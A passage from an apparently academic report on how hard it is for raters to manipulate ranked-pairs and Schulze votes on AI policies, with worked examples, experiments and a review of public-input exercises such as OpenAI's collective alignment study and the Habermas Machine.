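In practice, ranked pairs takes more computing to manipulate than Schulze only when there are about five or more policies, and mainly when a large coalition wants to be certain it hasn't missed a manipulation that works.

Bribery on a short slate also takes less computing than the general algorithm suggests. A briber may as well have every bribed rater rank the target first. With four policies, a bribe can replace any of 24 rankings with one of six, which gives 138 possible changes after excluding the six that leave the ballot the same. Testing every option therefore takes at most 138 counts of the votes for one bribe and 9,591 for two. Ten bribes allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, but each of the six margins can take only 21 values, so there are at most 21⁶, or about 86 million, sets of margins to consider. The briber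 must also check that the panel includes raters whose ballots can be changed to produce those margins.

A developer might try to make the calculation harder. Conitzer and Walsh describe voting rules designed for this, including one that adds a preliminary round in which the options meet in pairs and only the majority's choice from each pair advances. This often makes manipulation computationally hard when there are many options. But six policies can be paired off in only 15 ways, so even a coalition that doesn't know the pairings has to run just 15 versions of the count for each set of ballots. If the developer draws the pairings after the vote, the coalition's main difficulty is having to vote without knowing them, rather than the computation.

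### When it is enough to rank the leading policy last

Many strategic voters would put their target first and the policy they expect to win last, without searching for a better ballot. Voting theorists call ranking the expected winner last "burying".

With three policies, raters whose first choice is the target and whose second choice is the expected winner have only one lie worth considering, which is to bury the expected winner by ranking it last. The only other ballot with the target first is their honest one.

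With four policies, burying the winner can backfire. Suppose two raters honestly rank P > W > R > Q and want P to win. The other 21 raters vote as follows: five W > Q > P > R, five Q > P > R > W, four P > R > W > Q, three R > W > Q > P, and one each for P > W > Q > R, W > P > R > Q, R > Q > P > W and R > Q > W > P. Each column of the table shows the margins when the two raters both cast the ballot at the top of that column.

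| Margin | P, W, R, Q (honest) | P, R, Q, W (W last) | P, R, W, Q (W third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P over R | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| W over Q | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Q over P | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| R over W | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| P over W | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R over Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Winner under both rules | W | Q | P |

Honest ballots elect W. If the two raters bury W by ranking it last, they elect Q, their own last choice, whether they vote P, R, Q, W or P, Q, R, W. Q leads P head to head, and P can overcome this only through the chain from P to R to W to Q. The raters have to strengthen R against W without weakening W against Q, so they must rank W third. Of the six ballots that put P first, only P, R, W, Q elects P when both raters cast it.

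A program that tests all six rankings finds the right one immediately. The quick method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006 can miss it, depending on which ballots it starts from. If it starts from the honest ballots, which elect W, it then tests P only with ballots that rank W last, and those elect Q. The method is guaranteed to work only when the coalition can elect at most two different policies, and this coalition can elect any of three (P, Q or W).

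Burying may be enough for a very large coalition. In Durand's model, suppose everyone who prefers the second policy in the reference ranking to the first puts the second policy at the top of their ballot and the first at the bottom, leaving the others in the reference order. Under ranked pairs and Schulze, their chance of success then tends to one as the panel grows, as long as θ is below the critical value, which is 1/7 for any number of policies. Above that value, no other set of ballots is likely to work either, so in this model such a coalition gains almost nothing by searching for better ballots. The result doesn't extend to a coalition of two, as the example with P and W shows.

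### A quick test for a safe result

Sometimes a few comparisons are enough to rule out manipulation. Durand calls a policy c a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner if, for every rival d and every other policy e,

(number of raters who rank c above both d and e) > (number of raters who prefer d to c).

The condition must also hold when d and e are the same policy, in which case it means that c beats d head to head.

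The raters who prefer d to c cannot raise d's tally against c, because they all rank d above c already. To elect d, they would have to weaken c against some third policy e. But the raters who rank c above both d and e have no reason to help, and their votes alone give c a larger tally against e than d has against c. Durand proves that in this case no coalition of any size can gain under ranked pairs, Schulze or maximin. The test takes (m−1)² comparisons for m policies, or 16 for five and 36 for seven.

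A result can fail the test and still be safe. Durand gives an election with 11 voters, of whom five rank B, A, C, four rank A, C, B and two rank C, A, B. A wins, but only four voters rank A above both B and C, while five prefer B to A, so A is not pair-safe. Those five still cannot elect B, because the other six rank both A and C above it. The two voters who prefer C to A cannot overcome A's 9–2 lead over C.

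A developer could run this test before announcing a result. If the winner passes, no honest voter could have done better by joining a coalition, so it doesn't matter how much computing the raters had. If the winner fails, the developer can run the searches described above.

### Experiments with manipulation programs

Durand's tests on real rankings are the most direct evidence that NP-hardness does little to stop a program from analysing ranked pairs. The data came from Netflix ratings and from political elections collected by FairVote, a group that promotes ranked-choice voting:

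| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Elections analysed | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| Original elections behind them | 2,243 | 162 |
| Candidates | 3 to 11 | 3 to 11 |
| Voters | 1,000 to 91,880 | 1,560 to 299,107 |

Durand made the larger sets by randomly perturbing the original elections. Durand also used random noise to break ties between equal Netflix ratings and to fill in the incomplete FairVote ballots.

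For each election and rule, the software package SVVAMP checked whether any group of voters could gain by misreporting, and returned yes, no or undecided. Among elections with at least five candidates, Dodgson's rule had the highest share of undecided cases, about 5% in both datasets, followed by Copeland with 4% in the FairVote data. Ranked pairs and Schulze had fewer. The shares of manipulable elections under ranked pairs, Schulze, maximin and Young's rule, a related method, were within half a percentage point of one another and closely matched the share of elections without a pair-safe winner.

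If NP-hardness were a serious obstacle at this scale, the program would probably have had much more trouble with ranked pairs than with Schulze. However, Durand asked whether a coalition of any size could succeed, while a group of ten raters only needs to know whether ten are enough. The number of possible ballots matters for that narrower question. The 10,044 FairVote cases also come from only 162 elections, so they provide less independent evidence than 10,044 separate elections would.

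Earlier experiments tested other voting rules. Conitzer and Walsh review several on the single transferable vote, which is NP-hard to manipulate and is the same as instant runoff when there is one winner. One algorithm finds every candidate a lone voter can elect, and the number of steps it takes grows in proportion to n · 1.62^m for n voters and m candidates. For seven candidates, 1.62^m is about 29. Walsh tested the algorithm on much longer slates in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), and it often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

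For coalitions, Coleman and Teague gave a simple method whose running time grows with m!(n + mk), where m is the number of policies, n the number of honest raters and k the number of manipulators. With five policies, 1,000 honest raters and 100 manipulators, this is 180,000. They also found that a small coalition could often change the order in which candidates dropped out. Walsh ran experiments on the veto rule, under which the candidate with the fewest last places wins. He found it easy to find a manipulation by a weighted coalition, or to show that there was none, except in artificial elections that were almost exactly balanced.

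*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many famously hard problems are hardest at a threshold where the chance of a solution changes abruptly, while gradual changes often accompany easy problems. The paper proves that, for a broad class of voting rules, a coalition's chance of success changes gradually around the √n threshold when voters choose their rankings independently from the same distribution. It argues that manipulation may therefore not be hard in practice. The argument is only suggestive, because a gradual change doesn't guarantee that a problem is easy in the worst case. Ranked pairs is NP-hard to manipulate and Schulze is easy, even though both belong to this class.

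### Learning to manipulate with partial information

All these programs take every honest ballot as input. A lone rater with that information can simply try every ranking of a short slate. The calculation is harder when the rater knows only a summary of how the others will vote, because the rater must then judge each ranking by its average result over all the elections that fit the summary.

*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) studied whether neural networks can learn to manipulate elections. The researchers trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes, each for a particular voting rule, number of candidates and type of information. The elections had 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters, one of whom was the manipulator. Each network received the manipulator's utilities (numbers for how much that voter likes each candidate) and one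 of six kinds of information about the election, ranging from who would win if everyone voted honestly to the full table of margins. It then chose a ranking for the manipulator to submit.

They measured success by the average gain in utility over voting honestly, as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. They generated elections by drawing utilities at random, by clustering rankings around a common order, or by placing voters and candidates at random on a plane, where voters prefer nearby candidates.

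The eight rules were plurality, instant runoff, Borda, Black's rule, maximin, Nanson's rule, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. They did not include ranked pairs or Schulze, but Split Cycle is closely related to both. It deletes the weakest arrow in every cycle at once, and any candidate with no arrows left pointing at it wins. The winners under ranked pairs and Schulze are always among the Split Cycle winners.

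In the first two kinds of election, large enough networks learned to gain by voting strategically under all eight rules when they knew only which candidate won each head-to-head contest. Knowing the exact margins helped little, except under Borda and Black's rule. Borda was easy to exploit even for small networks, while maximin and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. In elections on the plane, even the best networks could not gain under maximin, Nanson's rule or Split Cycle.

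Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of options is unlimited, so it is a direct test of whether hardness results predict difficulty in practice. The networks still learned to gain by manipulating it in two of the three kinds of election.

The network's gain depended heavily on how much information it was given. Under instant runoff, a network given only the winner of an honest vote could still get 30–40% of a perfectly informed manipulator's gain. Under maximin and Split Cycle, its gain was negative or barely positive.

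The best possible gain from manipulation rose with the number of candidates, but the networks achieved a smaller share of it as the slate grew from three candidates to six. This suggests that a longer slate offers some protection against a poorly informed rater, even though exhaustive search remains trivial for a well-informed one.

The results for Stable Voting suggest that ranked pairs may not be as resistant to manipulation as Split Cycle. Stable Voting, which picks its winner from among the Split Cycle winners, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with ten. With ten voters, head-to-head ties are possible, and Stable Voting leaves fewer of them unresolved than rules such as maximin do. Ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking order always returns a single winner, so it may give a lone rater similar opportunities to manipulate the result.

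Many raters could consult a language model, though few would train a neural network. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether such models can find a profitable false ballot on their own. The model receives a voter's true ranking, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, and returns a ballot. A program then tries every ballot the voter could have cast and checks whether the model found the best one. The design calls for 9,600 responses, from four models given 600 elections in four prompt styles. It covers plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland. The paper gives reference scores from the exhaustive search but no results for the models.

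Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues kept the slates small to make the program's search easy. A rater facing three to six policies could likewise ask a language model to write the search program, instead of relying on the model to find the right ballot by reasoning.

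## Whether weighted or secret votes restore the hardness

Exhaustive search works on a short slate because raters with equal votes are interchangeable. Unequal weights remove this shortcut. A developer might weight raters so that the panel matches a population's age and education, or count a stakeholder organisation in proportion to its membership. In their paper on AI alignment, Conitzer and colleagues mention other possible reasons for weighting, such as giving experienced evaluators more weight or allowing for raters who influence one another. A rater of weight k counts as k raters who cast the same ballot.

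With five policies and the target first on every ballot, ten raters with equal weights can cast about 93 million combinations of ballots. If their weights all differ, the number rises to 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion. At a million counts per second, checking every combination takes a minute and a half with equal weights and two years with different ones.

### The claim that weights make ranked pairs hard

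Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that, under ranked pairs, the problem of electing a chosen policy with a weighted coalition is in P for slates of four or fewer policies. A short argument shows that the problem is easy on longer slates too. Their Theorem 7.3 states that it is NP-complete for every fixed slate of five or more policies, which would mean that weights bring back the barrier on some of the slates a developer might use, but the proof contains an error.

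The result for four policies is correct. Every member of the coalition can cast the same ballot, so the coalition acts like one rater with its combined weight and has six ballots to test.

For five policies, Hemaspaandra and colleagues started from Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. The numbers 3, 5 and 8 do, since 3 + 5 = 8. The proof multiplies each number by six and makes the results, here 18, 30 and 48, the weights of the coalition members. Besides the target P, there are four policies, which can be called Q₁, Q₂, R₁ and R₂. If every member ranks P first, Q₁ above R₁ and Q₂ above R₂, and the weights split evenly on the other two comparisons, the margins are:

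| Contest | Margin |
|---|---|
| R₁ over Q₂, and R₂ over Q₁ | at least 196 |
| P over Q₁, and P over Q₂ | 4 |
| Q₁ over R₁, and Q₂ over R₂ | 4 |
| R₁ over P, and R₂ over P | 2 |
| Q₁ against Q₂, and R₁ against R₂ | 0 |

R₁ and R₂ both beat P, so P needs a chain through Q₁ to R₁ and another through Q₂ to R₂. If the weights behind R₁ and R₂ are unequal, one beats the other by at least 6, and the developer adds the arrow from the winner to the loser before any arrow of margin 4. If that arrow runs from R₁ to R₂, it and the arrow from R₂ to Q₁ place R₁ above Q₁, which breaks the first chain. An arrow from R₂ to R₁ breaks the second chain in the same way. So P can win only if the coalition splits its weight exactly in half.

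The proof also needs P to win when the split is exact, but P then loses however the coalition votes. The arrows from Q₁ to R₁, R₁ to Q₂, Q₂ to R₂ and R₂ to Q₁ form a cycle. The developer adds the two large ones first and can then add only one of the other two without completing the cycle. If it adds the arrow from Q₁ to R₁, nothing places P above R₂, and R₂ wins. If it adds the arrow from Q₂ to R₂, R₁ wins.

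### Why one ballot is always enough under ranked pairs

Repairing the construction would not help, because a coalition never has to split its votes under ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking order. If some set of ballots elects P, the count produces a full collective ranking with P at the top. Every member of the coalition can cast that ranking as their ballot instead, and P still wins.

1. Every margin that agrees with the collective ranking stays the same or grows, and every margin that goes against it stays the same or shrinks.
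2. In the original count, the developer skipped an arrow that went against the ranking only because a chain of earlier arrows had already settled that pair the other way.
3. Each arrow in the chain is now at least as strong as before, and the skipped arrow is no stronger. The chain still comes first, so the developer skips the same arrow again.

The fixed order settles any ties as it did before, so the collective ranking doesn't change and P still wins. In the 23-rater election, for instance, C wins if one of the two C, B, A raters reports C, A, B and the other reports A, C, B. The collective ranking is then C, A, B, and C also wins if both raters report C, A, B.

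The argument holds for any weights and any number of policies. A weighted coalition has 24 ballots to test for five policies, 120 for six and 720 for seven, the same as under Schulze. Theorem 7.3 could therefore hold only if P equals NP. Conitzer and Walsh repeat the theorem in their table of results and list the complexity of blocking a policy under ranked pairs as open for four or more policies. Blocking is also easy on any fixed slate, because the coalition only has to elect one of the other policies.

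This also makes the long searches over split ballots unnecessary when votes are equal. Hemaspaandra and colleagues relied on the same faulty election for their belief that a coalition may need different ballots once there are five policies. Ranked pairs remains NP-hard to manipulate when the number of policies can grow without limit, because the number of rankings to test then grows too.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a more elaborate method for weighted coalitions in their Theorem 7.2. It extends the integer program so that each unknown is the number of coalition members with a particular weight who cast a particular ranking. Suppose a developer weights raters by five age groups and two levels of education, which gives up to ten weights. With five policies and ten weights, the program has 120 × 10 = 1,200 unknowns, or 240 if every member ranks the target first. The honest raters can have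 any number of different weights, because only their combined weight on each side of a contest enters the program. The theorem correctly shows that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of policies together with the number of different weights in the coalition, but testing 24 ballots gives the same answer with far less computation.

### Rules that weights do make hard

For several other rules, weights really do make manipulation NP-complete on a short slate. In their 2007 paper on elections with few candidates, Conitzer and colleagues worked out where this begins for a coalition that wants to elect a particular candidate:

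| Rule | Number of candidates from which manipulation is NP-complete |
|---|---|
| Borda, veto, instant runoff | 3 |
| Copeland, maximin | 4 |
| Plurality | never |

Müller and Kosub proved that weighted manipulation is computationally easy under Schulze for any number of policies, as it is under plurality. The Borda count is among the safest rules by this measure, yet it was the one that even small neural networks learned to exploit. Developers should therefore be wary of choosing a rule by this kind of hardness.

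The proof that the veto rule is hard to manipulate shows how little protection that hardness offers. Under this rule, the policy with the least total weight of last-place votes wins. Suppose honest raters with a combined weight of 15 rank A last, and a coalition with weights of 6, 10 and 16 wants A to win. The coalition must give B and C more than 15 each in last-place weight. It can do so only if the member of weight 16 ranks one of them last and the other two members rank the other last. Finding this split is again a Partition problem.

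Partition is hard only when the numbers are very large. Take a coalition of 30 members whose weights, measured in hundredths of a vote, add up to 6,000. There are about a billion ways to divide the members into two groups, but a group's weight can take at most 6,001 values. A program can list the possible values by adding one member at a time, which takes about 180,000 steps. The average weight would need eight digits for the list of values to be as long as the list of groups.

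Weighting software may well produce that many digits, but the coalition can round each weight to the nearest hundredth. Rounding changes the combined weight of 30 members by at most 0.15 of a vote, so it matters only if the result depends on a smaller difference.

Weights can also help a manipulator. If one stakeholder of weight 2 replaced the two C, B, A raters in the 23-rater election, that stakeholder could elect C by reporting C, A, B, without having to agree on a plan with anyone or trust them to follow it. When success depends on a coalition's size, the size that matters is its combined weight, so giving a few organisations large weights can reduce the number of participants who must coordinate.

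### When a rater does not know how the others will vote

Conitzer and Walsh explain that researchers usually defend the assumption that the manipulator knows every other ballot on the grounds that a problem that is hard with full information stays hard with less. This defence doesn't help when there are only a few policies, because the problem is then easy with full information and might become hard once the rater has to guess the other ballots.

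In the same 2007 paper, Conitzer and colleagues proved that this can happen even to a single rater with an ordinary vote. They started from a weighted election in which it is hard to tell whether a coalition can elect P, and changed it in three steps:

1. Replace each coalition member with a rater who is equally likely to cast any ranking. P now has some chance of winning exactly when the coalition could have elected it.
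2. Replace each rater of weight k with k ordinary raters who always vote alike.
3. Enlarge the whole panel until one ballot can no longer affect whether P wins, and add one rater, the manipulator.

It is then NP-hard to decide whether the manipulator has a ballot that gives P a chance of winning above a given threshold, even when the threshold is zero. The result holds for Borda, the veto rule and instant runoff with three candidates, and for maximin with four. A slightly different last step in the proof extends it to Copeland with four.

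A weighted coalition's problem is easy under Schulze and ranked pairs on a short slate, so these steps prove nothing about those two rules. But Conitzer and colleagues also proved that predicting the winner is NP-hard under approval voting, even though a weighted coalition's best ballot is obvious there. The idea behind that proof also works for Schulze and ranked pairs with only three policies.

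Suppose three raters will certainly vote P, A, B. The others belong to blocs of 30, 50 and 80 raters, perhaps the members of three organisations who follow their leaders' advice. Each bloc is equally likely to vote A, P, B or B, P, A, independently of the others. If the bloc of 80 opposes the other two, P beats both A and B by 3 votes and wins. Otherwise, the side with more raters elects its favourite. P therefore wins in 2 of the 8 equally likely cases. If the largest bloc had 90 members, P would have no chance. With many blocs of very different sizes, deciding whether P can win is the Partition problem.

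One more rater in this election cannot change whether P wins, so the hard calculation does not help that rater decide how to vote. The proofs for Borda and the other rules have the same feature. They show that it can be hard to predict the result, which isn't quite the same as showing that it is hard to find a profitable lie.

Conitzer and colleagues anticipated this objection. They described a rater who can either ensure that an acceptable candidate wins or give that up for a chance of electing a favourite. Under instant runoff, for example, a vote for a hopeless candidate may save that candidate from elimination and so change who wins later. The right choice depends on whether the favourite's chance is high enough, which is hard to compute. They only sketched the argument, but it shows that when the result is hard to predict, choosing a ballot can sometimes be hard too.

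The hardness proofs also depend on the input describing each bloc by a single ballot and the bloc's size, so that a bloc of a billion takes up hardly more space than a bloc of ten. Conitzer and colleagues note that the proofs no longer work if the input lists every rater separately. With 1,000 raters, the number on A's side can take at most 1,001 values, and a program can compute the probability of each by adding one bloc at a time.

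Answering the hard question also requires telling a one-in-a-billion chance from no chance, a difference that would hardly matter to a real rater. A rater choosing among the 120 rankings of five policies could simulate the other ballots 10,000 times and try every ranking on each simulated panel. That takes 1.2 million counts, or about a second. If the rater's ballot matters in 2.5% of cases, it will matter in about 250 of the simulated panels, which is usually enough to tell whether a false ballot does more good than harm.

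A rater needs some idea of how others vote to simulate them, though. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that their results might make people less concerned about manipulation, because voters commonly know little about one another. They seem right that voters lack this knowledge, but on a short slate the difficulty of computing a manipulation adds little to the protection that the lack of knowledge already gives.

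### A false ballot that can backfire

A coalition trying to elect C in the 23-rater election has to guess how the other raters will respond. Two raters who prefer A, then B, then C can make B win again by reporting B, A, C, but if three raters who prefer B, then C, then A retaliate by ranking C last, A would win.

| The two C, B, A raters report | Response | C over A | A over B | B over C | Winner |
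|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | None | 7 | 1 | 3 | B |
| C, A, B | None | 7 | 5 | 3 | C |
| C, A, B | Two A, B, C raters report B, A, C | 7 | 1 | 3 | B |
| C, A, B | Three B, C, A raters report B, A, C | 1 | 5 | 3 | A |
| C, B, A | Two A, B, C raters report B, A, C | 7 | −3 | 3 | B |

In the last row, the A, B, C raters defend B against a plan that the C, B, A raters don't carry out. They lose nothing by doing so, because B beats both rivals head to head and wins, as it would have anyway. The A, B, C raters could therefore cast these ballots as a precaution, without finding out what the C, B, A raters intend.

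The two raters who prefer C, then B, then A take a risk if they report C, A, B, because A, their last choice, could win. If they value B exactly halfway between C and A, the false ranking is worth the risk only if C is then more likely than A to win. No vote-counting algorithm can calculate how likely the other raters are to respond.

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied a more cautious voter, who lies only if the false ballot sometimes produces a better result than the honest one and never a worse one. They showed that under many common rules no such ballot exists for a voter who knows nothing about the other votes. Checking whether one exists is computationally easy under many common rules if the voter knows all the other votes, but often NP-hard if the voter knows only most of them.

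The lack of a safe lie is reassuring however many policies are on the slate. The NP-hardness is less reassuring when raters have equal votes and the slate is short. Raters are interchangeable if the manipulator knows the same things about them, so the number of ways to fill in the missing preferences grows only polynomially with the number of raters. Exhaustive search then works again, at least in principle.

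### What polls, interim tallies and released ballots reveal

A developer can decide how much raters learn before they vote. Holliday and colleagues gave their neural networks several kinds of information that a poll might contain. For the two C, B, A raters, some kinds would be much more useful than others:

| Information about the honest votes | In the 23-rater election | What the two raters learn |
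|---|---|---|
| Winner | B | Which policy to rank last, but not whether this would work |
| First choices | B 9, A 8, C 6 | C looks like the weakest policy |
| Head-to-head winners | A over B, B over C, C over A | There is a cycle, so raising A against B might help |
| Order of the margins | C over A, B over C, A over B | B wins because A's lead over B is the weakest link |
| Exact margins | 7, 3 and 1 | Two false ballots are enough to elect C alone, and one is not |

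If nobody else changes their vote, a developer who publishes the exact margins but keeps individual rankings secret hides nothing the coalition needs to calculate the effect of false ballots. Schulze and ranked pairs use only the margins, and the coalition can subtract its own honest ballots from them and add the false ones. The rankings would only help it judge which other voters might respond, and how.

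Holliday and colleagues point out that a voter with less complete information may be unable to draw enough simulated elections that fit the reported poll results. This computational difficulty comes from the missing information and would disappear if the developer published the margins.

A poll of part of the panel can show raters which contests are close, but rarely whether a few of them could change the result by voting strategically. Suppose a developer publishes margins estimated from a random 200 of 1,000 raters. In a close contest, the estimated margin for the whole panel has a standard error of about 63 votes, while ten raters who reverse their order of two policies move the margin by only 20.

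Interim tallies are more dangerous. If the developer displays running margins while voting is open, the last raters to vote have almost all the information that the manipulation problem assumes. The display would also help defenders. If it showed A's lead over B jumping to 5, any A, B, C raters who had not yet voted would have a reason to report B, A, C. Everybody would then have an incentive to wait before voting.

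Ballots released after voting closes cannot affect that vote, but they can help a coalition if the developer later puts revised drafts to the same panel or one recruited the same way, because old rankings are a good basis for simulating new ones. A full release would also let a coalition check whether enough ballots match the ranking its members agreed to cast.

The simplest precaution is to seal all ballots until the vote closes and then publish them. In their paper on AI alignment, Conitzer and colleagues agree that people may have less incentive to vote strategically when they don't know others' preferences, but warn that an organiser often cannot guarantee this ignorance. They compare relying on it to seeking computer security through obscurity. Raters talk to one another, stakeholders may campaign in public, and a large coalition can learn a good deal from its own members.

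They also mention that uncertainty about the voting rule might discourage strategic voting. In a vote on AI policies, this benefit doesn't seem worth the risk of manipulation by the developer. The 23 raters' honest ballots give a different winner under instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Borda count, so a developer that had not committed to a rule could look at the ballots and choose the result by choosing the rule. Sealing the ballots doesn't remove this risk, because the developer still sees them all.

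## Whether AI developers hold votes to which these results apply

The results on Schulze and ranked pairs concern votes in which a developer commits to a voting rule in advance, raters rank a short list of policies, and the winning policy takes effect. Developers and their partners have consulted people in several ways since 2023, but none of the exercises in this table meets all three conditions.

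| Exercise | Participants | What they judged | What happened to the answers | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk priorities, June 2023 | Members of the public | Pairs of statements about AI safety | Organisers reported the public's priorities | OpenAI |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Short statements, by agreeing or disagreeing | Researchers wrote principles and trained a model on them | Anthropic |
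| Habermas Machine, 2024 | Discussion groups | Political questions, in their own words | A model predicted rankings, and Schulze picked a statement | Nobody, since no AI policy was at stake |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four responses to each prompt | Researchers proposed changes to OpenAI's rules for its models | OpenAI |

A binding vote of this kind would be feasible. The Debian project, whose volunteers maintain a free operating system, uses the Schulze method to decide its general resolutions. But no developer in the four exercises gave participants comparable authority over how a model behaves.

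### OpenAI's collective alignment study

The exercise in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) comes closest to such a vote. It concerned the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

OpenAI asked participants to rank responses to prompts, not to vote on the wording of the Spec. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which the company had picked because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI generated three of these to cover a range of realistic opinions on how to answer, and added one from its model GPT-4o. Participants also explained their rankings, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

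Schulze and ranked pairs could take participants' full rankings of the four responses as input, but OpenAI used the rankings to find out where the public disagreed with the Spec. It built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that ranked the same four responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

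OpenAI then tried two ways of turning these gaps into amendments:

- In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The Ranker re-ranked the responses under each proposal, and the procedure kept the proposals that brought it closer to the participants' rankings.
- In the other version, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported each one, opposed it or had no bearing on it.

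A coalition could have influenced the automated version without any difficult calculation. If its members wanted a more permissive Spec, they could have always ranked the most permissive response first. Permissive amendments would then have matched the participants' rankings better and been more likely to survive. The process had no cycle to exploit or weakest link to strengthen, so the complexity of manipulating Schulze and ranked pairs has no bearing on this. In the other version, the coalition would also have had to supply suitable reasons, which a language model could have written.

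The last stage would have been harder to influence. OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the rankings could not show. They adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside. OpenAI also warned that public input was less likely to change rules that stood higher in the Spec's order of authority.

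*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from the same research programme, pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria from the crowd, so a reader can see why people preferred one response to another. Scores built from these criteria also predicted rankings that the method had not used. The criteria could help a developer notice a group whose rankings do not fit its stated values, although a careful group would make the two agree.

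### What public input has changed in the Model Spec

Public input has changed the Spec, but only through OpenAI's own decisions. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of its changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the collective alignment process with several improvements in the September 2025 update, in the sections on safety boundaries and seeking the truth. The entries for the next three updates, in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, do not mention the process. Those updates dealt mainly with mental health, teenagers, instructions in complex interactions and unsupported premises.

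According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Changes regularly come from public feedback, problems that staff find, new safety policies and new products. The company said it was still investing in collective alignment.

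In October 2026 OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised the Spec around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was asking the public where they disagreed with the new balance. OpenAI said that it writes the Spec and will keep improving it as it learns from research, use and feedback (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Neither account mentions a public consultation before the rewrite. Some passages may well go back to the 2025 study, since OpenAI was revising an existing document, but it is unclear how much public input shaped the new version.

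People who comment on a finished draft cast no ballots, so they cannot vote strategically. A campaign can send in thousands of similar comments, but it succeeds only if the developer's staff find it persuasive or feel obliged to respond.

### Votes on separate statements

Other consultations asked people about single statements instead of whole policies. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with public participation in decisions about technology, ran an exercise with OpenAI as a "committed audience". According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two ways of completing a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of when making AI safe for the public, and picked one. They could also add their own concerns, so the list grew during the voting. A theorem about a fixed number of options has little bearing on a vote of this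 kind.

In Anthropic's experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) collected principles from about 1,000 Americans through Polis, an online platform where people agree or disagree with short statements. They turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. The model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks.

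Participants did not choose between this constitution and Anthropic's own, and the model was a research model. Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024, but this was again the company's choice.

If each statement passes or fails on its own votes, participants have a reason to vote dishonestly only when their view of one statement depends on whether another passes. This is often the case with principles for an AI model.

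OpenAI also funded about ten small trials of democratic methods, and one of the teams, Inclusive.AI, gave participants voting tokens to spread over many statements. Tokens let people express how strongly they feel, but they encourage different tactics. A participant who expects a favourite statement to pass easily does better to give it none and put the tokens on a statement whose result is uncertain.

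Many of the funded teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Such changes could matter as much as a small coalition. If 50 of 1,000 raters change their minds about two policies overnight, each in a random direction, the margin typically moves by about 14 votes. Seven coordinated raters could move it equally far by reversing their ranking of the two policies. A developer who repeats a close vote may therefore get a different winner even if every ballot is honest.

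### The Habermas Machine uses Schulze without collecting ballots

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, uses the Schulze method to count rankings. It is meant to find a statement on a political question that a divided group can accept. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several statements from them. Another model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system applies Schulze to the predicted rankings and returns the winner to the group.

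A participant can influence that count only through their written opinion. In the 23-rater election, the two raters who prefer C, then B, then A succeeded by reporting C, A, B. Here they would have to write opinions that lead the model to predict that ranking, perhaps by attacking B's central idea and being polite about A's.

The two raters can easily work out which ranking they need, since manipulating Schulze is computationally easy on a slate of any length. The complexity theorems do not address how to get the model to predict that ranking. They take the slate and the other ballots as given, but here the drafts on the slate do not exist until everyone has written an opinion. A misleading opinion may also change the drafts, so the policy that the two raters meant to help might never appear.

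A participant with a copy of the predicting model could try many versions of an opinion and keep the best, but would have to guess without one. Any protection in such a system therefore comes from keeping the model private and from the drafts being hard to predict, not from NP-hardness.

### Ordinary reward learning behaves like the Borda count

Far more human judgments enter AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback than through public consultations. This training method contains an unannounced voting rule, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies.

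In the usual method, raters compare pairs of responses to a prompt and the developer trains a reward model, which gives every response y a score r(y). The method assumes that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training finds the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. These scores recover the raters' taste if they all share the same one and differ only through random error, but if they really disagree, training still has to reduce their conflicting preferences to one set of scores.

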